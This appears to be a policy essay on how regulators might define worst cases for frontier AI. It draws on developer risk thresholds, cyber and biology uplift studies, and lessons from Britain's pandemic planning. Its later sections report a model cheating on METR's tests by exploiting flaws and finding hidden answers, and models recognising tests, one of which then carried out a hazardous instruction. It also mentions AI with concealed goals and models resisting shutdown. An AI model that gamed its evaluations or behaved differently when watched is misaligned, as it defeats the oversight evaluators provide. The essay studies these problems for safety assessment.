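| OpenAI: Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
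| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal alone |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
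| Anthropic: CB-2 | Replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons with potential for catastrophic harm |

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model would meet it by letting a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to companies' documents, describes the earlier version as covering help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the change a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist sounds harder than helping a team that already has experts, so a model could conceivably have met the old wording and not the new one.

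Most of these thresholds concern uplift, which is how much more someone achieves with the model than with the other means available, so the result depends on what those other means are. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The open-weight study gave extra weight to comparisons with models that people could already download.

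The choice of baseline makes a large difference over time. Suppose that each of five new models raises a novice's chance of success by 2 percentage points over the one before. Every release looks minor compared with the previous model, but by the fifth the total increase over a fixed baseline is 10 points. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large step. A fixed baseline therefore seems better for defining a worst case, even if the latest rival model is a fair comparison when deciding what one release will change.

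None of the thresholds in the table is tied to a specific test score. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one, and OpenAI relies on a holistic judgement that also considers the quality of the tests. The companies' thresholds for AI that automates AI research are closer to numerical. OpenAI would treat a model as Critical if, for several months, it produced generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress. These measures are easier to check than "meaningful" help, but OpenAI calls its own a lagging indicator because it registers the acceleration after it has started.

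OpenAI's framework also shows that this approach tends to leave out dangers that are hard to measure. The company sets High and Critical levels only for abilities that meet five criteria. The first is an identifiable causal route to severe harm, which closely resembles HSE's plausible causal hypothesis. Another is that evaluations can measure the ability. HSE has no such requirement, and one would make little sense because its method exists for hazards that nobody can measure well.

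OpenAI's criteria put a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, or to undermine its own safeguards, in a separate group for further research. OpenAI may still demand stronger safeguards if it finds such abilities, but it has no High or Critical level for them. Chin observes that developers' tests usually cover weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, and adds gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk outside that group. A worst case derived entirely from measured thresholds will describe misuse most precisely, and will describe only vaguely, or omit, some of the dangers experts disagree about most.

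### Tests with many steps

Hacking puzzles measure skills separately, but in a real attack an attacker has to combine them. OpenAI tried to test this ability with the simulated networks in its study. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses a longer exercise of the same kind, a 32-step simulated attack on a network.

A simple calculation shows why a model can go quite suddenly from failing such a test to passing it. Suppose a model must complete all 32 steps in order, has the same chance of success at each, and cannot retry.

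| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that succeeds at 90% of the steps in a long attack looks almost harmless if testers record only complete attacks. Halving its error rate at each step makes a complete attack about six times as likely. The change may be less abrupt in practice, because models can often retry and steps vary in difficulty. But testers should still report how far a model gets, and apply the margin to its reliability at each step rather than to its rate of complete attacks.

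For the same reason, a score of zero on a long test doesn't show how far a model is from passing. In August 2025, when no model could finish OpenAI's simulated attacks without hints, Wallace and colleagues judged every model they had evaluated to be meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. One year later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

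### From ability to damage

Even a perfect test wouldn't tell a regulator how much harm to expect. Ziosi and colleagues stress that evaluations measure what a model can do and not the risk it poses. The gap is easiest to see in a calculation of the yearly damage from one kind of attack:

yearly damage = capable groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

The numbers below are invented. They describe ransomware attacks before and after the release of a model that makes them easier.

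| | Before release | After release | What an evaluation can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 50 | 200 | How much skill an attack still requires, but not how many people want to carry one out |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 4 | How much time the model saves, but not how criminals will use that time |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | A good deal, if the test's defences resemble real ones |
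| Damage per success | £20 million | £20 million | Very little |
| **Successful attacks each year** | **5** | **80** | |
| **Yearly damage** | **£100 million** | **£1.6 billion** | |

The damage rises sixteenfold, but only a factor of two comes from the chance of success, which is the term that tests inform best. The other factor of eight comes from the number of groups and how often they attack, and an evaluator mostly has to assume both. If the model brought the number of capable groups to 1,000 instead of 200, the yearly damage would be £8 billion with the same test scores.

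An employer knows roughly how many people handle a suspected carcinogen, but nobody has a similar estimate of how many people would attack a company if they could.

The terms also affect one another. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many tries may be practical for a well-funded group searching published software for flaws on its own computers, but much less so against a live network, where repeated failures may alert the defenders. The chance of success depends on how many tries an attacker can make unnoticed, as well as on the model.

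Defenders can use the model too. If they used it to repair enough flaws to bring attackers' chance of success back to 5%, the yearly damage after release would be £800 million, half the figure in the table. A test against fixed defences can't measure this effect or show whether defenders will act in time.

The £1.6 billion is the expected yearly harm under the assumed numbers, not yet a worst case. To get one, the regulator might double the chance of success as a margin for weak elicitation, and double the number of capable groups in case using the model takes less skill than the tests suggested. The yearly damage would then be £6.4 billion. But this is still an average, and very different patterns of harm could produce the same average. Eighty attacks a year at £20 million each cost as much in the long run as one attack every ten years at £16 billion. The second pattern is much closer to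 what people mean by a catastrophe, and it might occur if thousands of companies relied on the same software. To include it, the regulator would have to study how companies depend on one another, which tests of the model can't reveal.

Capability evaluations therefore constrain only one part of the worst case, and the regulator still has to justify the rest.

### What risk modelling adds

Risk modelling is meant to supply those reasons by tracing how a hazard could lead to harm and estimating each stage. Engineers at nuclear power stations have long used fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which trace a single failure forward to its possible outcomes. They can then estimate the chance of the whole sequence from records of how often pumps and valves fail.

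Ziosi and colleagues describe several attempts to adapt such methods to AI. In one, Rodriguez and colleagues look for the bottlenecks in typical cyberattacks and estimate how much AI lowers the cost of overcoming each one. These estimates give an analyst some basis for changing the assumed number of attackers or attempts, since more people will attempt an attack that costs less.

A method by Murray and colleagues comes closer to a complete estimate. The analyst chooses representative scenarios, breaks each into a sequence of events, and identifies the quantities that matter, such as the number of attackers and the likelihood that each stage succeeds. The analyst first estimates these quantities for a world without AI, as a baseline, then uses test scores as evidence of how far a model would change them. The estimates are combined statistically into an overall risk. Researchers have applied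 this method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

Cyberattacks suit the method because they happen often, so records of past attacks can inform the baseline and reports of new ones can help check the estimates. Figures based on some evidence could then replace the invented 50 groups and £20 million. The hardest step is estimating a real attacker's chance of success from a test score. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to fit evaluation results into a wider model. They list combining test scores with incident reports, usage data and uplift studies as an open problem.

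For rare and severe harms, there may be no records to use. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that analysts may have to ask experts for the missing numbers, though nobody has worked out how far to trust the answers for frontier AI. Relying on experts partly brings back the disagreement that the tests were supposed to avoid, but the experts answer narrower questions. Someone who can't sensibly estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe may know a good deal about how many groups could handle a dangerous pathogen, or how quickly a hospital could restore its computers. If two experts disagree, analysts can also use the model to see which number they disagree about and how much it affects the result.

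Loss of control is harder to treat in this way. Analysts have no past cases from which to estimate a baseline, and they may not know all the stages. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a single numerical score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. They add that a frontier model may have a family of interacting harmful scenarios for each risk, rather than one dominant scenario.

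## The case for several scenarios instead of one

A frontier model could cause harm in several different ways, and a regulator who prepares for only one of them may be unable to deal with the others. Some risk advisers therefore think that no single worst case should decide what a government does. For years, Britain planned for each kind of emergency around one severe scenario, but Covid-19 matched none of those scenarios.

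### How Britain built its worst cases

Before the pandemic, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, produced the UK's national risk assessments with help from other departments. The National Risk Assessment covered emergencies inside the country over the next five years, and the National Security Risk Assessment covered wider threats over the next 20. The Secretariat merged them in 2019 and kept the second name. Both were secret, but since 2008 the government has also published a version for the public, the National Risk Register.

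The Secretariat grouped similar risks and represented each group by one reasonable worst-case scenario, meant to be severe but believable. Each scenario described how the emergency would unfold, how likely it was and how much harm it would do. For infectious diseases, the Department of Health (later Health and Social Care) designed the scenarios, with advice from its Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens.

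A scenario had to represent the consequences of its group well and be likely enough to include. In 2014 and 2016 the Secretariat left out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. In 2019 the cut-off was 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years. HSE's method has no such minimum, but the Secretariat's would not necessarily have excluded AI. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Spread evenly over eight years, that is about 1 in 80,000 a year, or 1 in 16,000 over five years, which is narrowly above both cut-offs.

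The method had known weaknesses. The Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks*, written soon after the Japanese earthquake of 2011, pointed out that worst cases are hard to compare with one another. The worst flood and the worst tornado may differ in likelihood as well as in damage, so ranking them by damage alone is misleading. Some worst cases also have a natural limit, as when the capacity of the largest airliner caps the loss of passengers from a single plane crash. The height of the worst tsunami has no such limit and is a matter of expert judgement, and the worst case for frontier AI is more like this.

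### 820,000 deaths or 200

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined this system. Its chair, Baroness Hallett (2024), concluded in the *Module 1 report* that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The national assessments contained only two worst cases for human infectious disease, and they differed greatly in size.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from an emerging infectious disease |
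|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 was an emerging infectious disease, but its UK death toll fell between the figures for the two scenarios. More than 200,000 people in the UK have died with it on their death certificates, which is over a thousand times the 2019 figure for a new disease and about a quarter of the figure for influenza, even though lockdowns and vaccines kept the number down.

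The figure of 200 came from severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus that caused an outbreak in 2002 and 2003 and then disappeared. The expert committee had said another such event was likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. The department nevertheless used SARS as its only model for a new disease. Hallett calls this a significant error because it implied that any new disease other than influenza would spread too poorly to cause a pandemic.

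The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about the response. The influenza figure left out the effect of any government measures because officials couldn't predict it. The figure for a new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. This accounted for part of the difference between 820,000 and 200, so anyone who compared the two numbers would have thought the new disease far milder than the evidence showed. A developer who counted a model's safeguards when working out its worst case would make the same mistake.

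The protection may not have existed either. From 2008 to 2019, the assessments repeatedly said the department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for it, she received only interim plans from two public health agencies, one of them marked for internal use. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

Before Covid-19, SARS and a related disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome, had shown what coronaviruses could do, and one that spread more easily was foreseeable. Hallett rejects the claim by several witnesses that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. In HSE's terms, experts faced uncertainty and not ignorance, because they knew the type of hazard but not how bad the next example would be. Applying HSE's rule to that uncertainty would have moved the worst case towards the "worst case possible",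 but the department instead used the one past outbreak it had good data on.

### What else the Inquiry criticised

Hallett also thinks the assessments gave too much weight to likelihood. She agrees with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which in 2021 carried out the first external review of the National Security Risk Assessment. The Academy advised the government to prioritise risks mainly by their impact and the country's ability to deal with them, because nobody can estimate likelihood with much confidence across all risks. It also advised officials to write a range of scenarios for each risk.

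A single scenario can confuse people about likelihood. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, a briefing for him put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. A minister could easily take this to mean a 3% chance of 750,000 deaths. But the 3% covered every influenza pandemic, including mild ones, so the chance of the worst case must have been lower. The briefing would have been much harder to misread if it had given a mild, a moderate and a severe scenario, each with its own likelihood.

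Dame Deirdre Hine's review of the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic reported unease that people could mistake the worst case for a prediction. Something similar seems to have happened in 2020. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports that the former cabinet secretary Lord Sedwill told the Inquiry that the government was slow to act because it concentrated on how likely the worst case was and gave too little attention to what was likely to happen. Ministers might have found an intermediate scenario easier to believe.

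More scenarios might not have been enough, though. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports Hallett's later finding that all four UK governments knew early in 2020 that up to 80% of the population could be infected in the reasonable worst case, and that their response was still "too little, too late". By then they had a severe scenario for the right disease, so having too few scenarios cannot explain the whole failure.

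Because the influenza scenario left out any response, planners also neglected prevention. They treated its deaths as inevitable and prepared to cope with, for instance, large numbers of bodies and patients, instead of asking how to stop the disease spreading. Hancock called this a failure of doctrine. Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, agreed only in part, since he thought it sensible to have a plan for when all else fails. Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He repeated the point twice in 2014.

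This complicates HSE's practice of choosing the scenario first and the protection afterwards. Leaving protection out of the influenza scenario showed the danger accurately, but the planners never went on to choose the protection. They could have estimated the deaths with and without each measure. The same comparison for a frontier model would show how much harm its safeguards prevent and how much would follow if they failed.

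The assessments also treated emergencies one at a time, even though one emergency can set off another and the response can do damage of its own. An official board noted in 2022 that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020, and that no risk assessment had covered the effects of such measures. Sir Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, had warned the Secretariat about linked risks in July 2019, and the *Blackett Review* had recommended considering them years earlier. Sunstein's complaint that regulators overlook the harm done by precautions applies here too, although these officials had not considered the precaution at all.

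### The recommendation and the problem of capacity

Hallett recommended that the four governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. She wanted risk assessments to cover a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and to consider prevention, linked risks, long-term risks and the effects on vulnerable people. She also wanted them to reflect what the country could do in an emergency.

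In reply, the UK Government (2025) broadly accepted her recommendations and agreed that planning should not depend on a single scenario. The 2022 assessment had already included more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases, and officials now update risks several times a year. The Cabinet Office's July progress report, *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), describes new panels of outside experts who challenge the assumptions. It also describes early work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that would test the country's capabilities against a broader range of scenarios. In its March 2026 response to the Inquiry's second report, the UK Government said it had drafted a plan for each catastrophic risk, setting out who would make decisions and how.

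These are real changes, but they may fall short of what Hallett asked for. The Cabinet Office planned to start reviewing in late 2025 how to refer to additional scenarios "more prominently". This suggests that the single worst case would remain the main scenario and the others would supplement it.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the old approach. She told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The system used a good risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed, and relied on adapting them quickly when something different happened. She said that planning for many pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and that the Secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity".

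Writing several scenarios for each risk quickly adds to the work. An office that handles 100 risks and writes five scenarios for each has 500 scenarios to maintain. If it also checks how each pair of risks might interact, it has 4,950 pairs to consider. Officials who try to cover everything may produce a file so long that no minister reads it.

But just one more scenario, a new disease that spread as easily as influenza, would have filled the worst gap before Covid-19. Her alternative also depended on having capabilities that officials could adapt. A country practised in large-scale testing and contact tracing could have used both against many diseases, but the influenza scenario gave nobody a reason to build them. The capacity problem is a good argument for limiting planning to a few very different scenarios, but not for limiting it to one.

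### Five futures for AI

The British government already uses several scenarios to think about AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures, developed with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It scores each future from 1 to 5 on six measures: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it replaces and how far countries cooperate.

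| Scenario | AI ability by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Security measures contain most harms, and the economy gains little |
| Open Frontier | The same | Freely available models almost match the best closed ones, and attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Allies agree on safety standards, people stay involved in most work, and the economy booms |
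| Transformation Economy | The same | AI is generally safe but replaces many workers, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries race and neglect safety, while AI systems with concealed goals gain control over critical systems |

The first two rows are the most useful for defining a worst case. AI capability scores 1 in both, but security scores 4 in Slow Burn and 2 in Open Frontier. A tester who measured the best models in each future might get the same results, yet malicious use would be far more damaging in Open Frontier, because more people would have strong models and defences would be weaker. A worst case based only on capability evaluations would not account for this difference.

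An official can test a policy by asking how it would fare in each future, without knowing how likely any of them is. Delaying the release of the most capable closed models until they have stronger safeguards would do little harm and perhaps little good in Slow Burn. In Open Frontier it would mostly fail, because criminals could download something nearly as capable. In Take-Off it might matter enormously, but American companies would control the leading systems, and Britain would need their cooperation or that of the United States. Paying hospitals to keep working when their computers fail would help in most of the five futures.

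The Government Office for Science deliberately gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. Ordinary probabilities would be hard to assign anyway, because the scenarios overlap and the world could move from one to another, so their chances need not add up to 100%. But without likelihoods, the scenarios can't settle a choice between policies that do well in different futures. If an expensive safeguard is worthwhile only in the Take-Off scenario, a minister has to decide whether Take-Off is likely enough to justify the expense, and the experts disagreed about how likely it is.

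Severity was also not a criterion for choosing the five futures. For the original set, made in 2023, the Government Office for Science combined the two extremes of five uncertainties in all 32 possible ways. It removed the combinations that made little sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. This is a practical answer to Hammond's problem of capacity. For the 2026 set, the office added Augmented Growth for balance, which is a sensible aim for general planning but is unrelated to finding a worst case.

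Take-Off is the most dangerous of the five scenarios, and its summary ends with AI systems that could cause severe harm. The office warns separately that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if the government does nothing. A regulator following HSE's method could work out a credible worst case within each scenario. In Open Frontier, it might be a wave of attacks by criminals using downloaded models, and in Take-Off, a loss of control over power or water supplies. These would need quite different controls. The office encourages departments to develop the scenarios further for their own areas.

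All five scenarios leave out any action by the British government, as the influenza scenario did. In these five, the omission lets officials add a policy and see what difference it makes, and the scenarios will mislead only if officials forget to do that.

### AI in the national risk assessments

The UK Government's other main account of AI risk is in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It covers 26 long-term problems that wear down the economy, security or way of life, including AI's growing use and abilities. The National Risk Register remains the main public assessment of acute risks, meaning events severe enough to need an emergency response.

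The analysis used workshops, existing scenarios and maps of how risks affect one another instead of the usual estimates of probability and impact, on the grounds that those estimates work less well for widespread and lasting problems. It therefore gives no single worst case for AI comparable to the 820,000 deaths from influenza.

The term "chronic risk" reasonably describes Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, in which AI slowly makes many institutions fragile, but it is a poor description of a sudden catastrophe. A model that escaped its developer's control and shut down the electricity grid would cause an acute emergency by the government's definition. The analysis partly allows for this by stating that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious. In one of its sample exercises, criminals use AI to design better ransomware while companies can't find enough skilled staff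 to defend themselves.

Treating AI as something that aggravates other emergencies works well for cyberattacks, because officials already have a cyberattack scenario and can make it more severe. It works less well for an emergency that only AI could cause, because somebody would have to notice that the existing scenarios didn't cover it, just as somebody should have noticed the missing pandemic scenario.

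### When nobody can list the possible events

A government could write many scenarios and still omit the one that happens. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that more effort alone would not solve this problem for frontier AI. Regulators assessing a new medicine know what liver damage is and need to find out how often the medicine causes it. With frontier AI, they don't yet know all the kinds of damage to look for, a condition HSE calls ignorance.

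Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They warn against inferring future dangers only from past ones, which is how SARS came to stand for every new disease. To explain the effect on estimates of risk, they borrow a simple model from insurance:

total loss = loss from event 1 + loss from event 2 + … + loss from event *N*

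Both the number of events, *N*, and the size of each loss are uncertain. The expected yearly loss is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss from each. In an invented example, familiar AI incidents happen twice a year and cost £50 million each, so an analyst who looks only at history expects to lose £100 million a year. If someone then imagines a disaster that would cost £20 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss rises by £200 million, to £300 million. The danger has not changed, but the first estimate was too low. The second may also be too low, and the calculation cannot show by how much.

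They propose to do this imagining systematically. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and decision-makers would use the results. The two groups would then repeat the process so that fewer events remained unimagined. The American government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In its 2024 exercise, it described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, specified the wind direction, and asked insurers what the attack would cost them.

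Insurers can answer the second half of that question fairly well, because they know which buildings they cover. But an underwriter's estimate of the likelihood of an unprecedented AI disaster could be as much of a guess as anyone else's. Adding detail to a story may also make it seem more likely, even though each detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues hope that independent underwriters would correct for this by giving little weight to elaborate but implausible stories, so that the exercise would check alarm as well as complacency. They accept that it can't remove the underlying ignorance.

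A set of scenarios can still help with events that aren't in it, because different emergencies often call for the same capabilities. Hallett suggests that officials should work backwards from what the country can do as well as forwards from the risks. A country that can test for a disease and trace contacts on a large scale, for example, is in less danger from many possible diseases, including some that nobody has described. For AI, the equivalent might be the ability to detect a serious incident quickly, cut a model off from the computers it runs on, and keep hospitals and power stations working without it. A government with those abilities would be better prepared for a stolen model, a criminal gang or a system acting against its operators. But they would help only if people had time to respond, and they wouldn't help a regulator decide whether to allow a particular model's release.

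## Whether test results bound the harm an AI system could do

A regulator deciding on a particular release needs some idea of the most harm the model could do. Supporters of capability evaluations think tests can supply this limit if the assessor adds a margin for what the tests miss. That margin has to be larger than the errors in the tests, which go in both directions. The models that multiplied beginners' scores on biology questions in 2025 gave them no clear advantage in a laboratory. A year later, testers could not measure a newer model's ability to within a factor of 20.

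### Beginners in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who later helped run a laboratory trial recalls that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions about failed experiments in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could use both the internet and the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together modelled how a scientist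 makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions.

Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it, compared with five of the 76 without. A difference of one person is too small to show whether AI helped or got in the way, but almost everyone had expected a large benefit.

| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
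|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better in smaller ways. More of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them learned to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success.

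For a worst case, the top of the interval matters more than the middle. On the core sequence it was 2.35, which would raise a beginner's chance of success from 6.6% to about 15%. The trial therefore provides some bound, since a fivefold improvement looks very unlikely for these people with these models. But so few participants succeeded that the trial could have missed even a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence. A regulator who took "no significant difference" to mean "no effect" would be treating a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of no risk, which HSE warns against.

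### Why written tests gave a different answer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners many of the same models but set them biology problems to solve at a computer. The beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. An assessor who had only this result might have multiplied the internet group's 6.6% completion rate by 4.16 and expected 27% of beginners with AI to complete the core sequence. The forecasters had also expected 27%, but the actual figure was about a fifth of that.

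One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills people can't easily learn from text, such as handling equipment and recognising healthy cells. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If this were the only explanation, it would be reassuring, because a model that wrote better answers would still be little help in the laboratory.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a less reassuring explanation, based on the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one core task, participants had to choose the right materials before starting any practical work, a choice a model could in principle have made for them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 finished the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues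 found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate among those who could have succeeded from 21% to 41%.

Many of the others had followed bad advice. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, one of the trial's authors said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

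Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had received good advice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly despite poor advice were likely more able than the rest. Even so, a better model could clearly have raised the success rate even if the participants' practical skills had been no better.

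*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a weak defence. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, even though the organisers provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Inexperience seems to be a real barrier, though a lower one than the headline result suggests.

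### Skilled users and newer models

The trial can't show what AI does for people who already know some biology. Such people are better at spotting a wrong answer and asking a useful follow-up question, and Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why other studies found AI speeding up trained researchers. This gap is serious because a worst case for biological attack could easily involve a few skilled people instead of a beginner. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

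The METR post calls for pilot trials with experts to begin now, but says they will be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than beginners, and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

There is little newer evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed. In one study, models without safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon, whereas earlier studies had found little or no effect. In November, the AI developer Reflection published its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small trial, without laboratory work, of whether its Beam model helped beginners plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. Reflection concluded that neither model offers beginners material help, but it acknowledged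 the small sample and one extreme result. Given those weaknesses, it would be better to conclude that the answer is unknown. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage, so the main laboratory evidence still concerns models that are more than a year old.

The 2025 trial brought experts closer together, which the search for cruxes about extinction largely failed to do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk fell into a noticeably narrower range once the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's answers. It is unclear how much each contributed. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. An assessor therefore can't simply multiply the risk of an attack by the measured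 uplift.

### When the model cheats

Testing software skills is easier in one respect, because the model does the work itself and no beginner has to carry it out. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. It exploited flaws in the tests or broke their rules, for instance by finding an answer that was meant to be hidden. Its test result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

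| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest is about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A regulator who relied on it would have had no reason to think GPT-5.6 Sol unusually capable. The highest, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so it sets hardly any limit on what the model could do.

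Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to test whether a model can do a job honestly. It makes less sense when defining a worst case, because finding a way around restrictions is a useful skill for an attacker. But counting it as success is wrong too, because a model that finds a hidden answer to a week-long task has not shown that it can do a week's work. An assessor would do better to treat the cheating as evidence of a separate ability and leave the time horizon uncertain.

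METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, and that it had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This is a sensible judgement of the model's probable capability, but a regulator defining a worst case needs to know how capable it could be. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

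### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models often do detect this, and introduces a tool that measures how easily models recognise a given test.

It is much less clear how far suspecting a test changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a simulated robot, and examined whatever reasoning the models revealed. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of the tasks that needed a single reply and in 6% of the longer robot tasks. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed suspicion and in 39% of the others, but the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model identified the simulation,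 considered whether to refuse, and then carried out the hazardous instruction.

Suppose that suspicion did cause the whole difference for DeepSeek's model, and that its expected unsafe rate in real use is therefore 39%. If the model suspected a test in a fifth of the episodes, the measured rate would be 36%. If it suspected a test every time, the measured rate would be 24%, and the real rate would be more than half as high again. Tests therefore understate the unsafe rate only slightly when models rarely recognise them, but the error grows as models get better at recognising tests.

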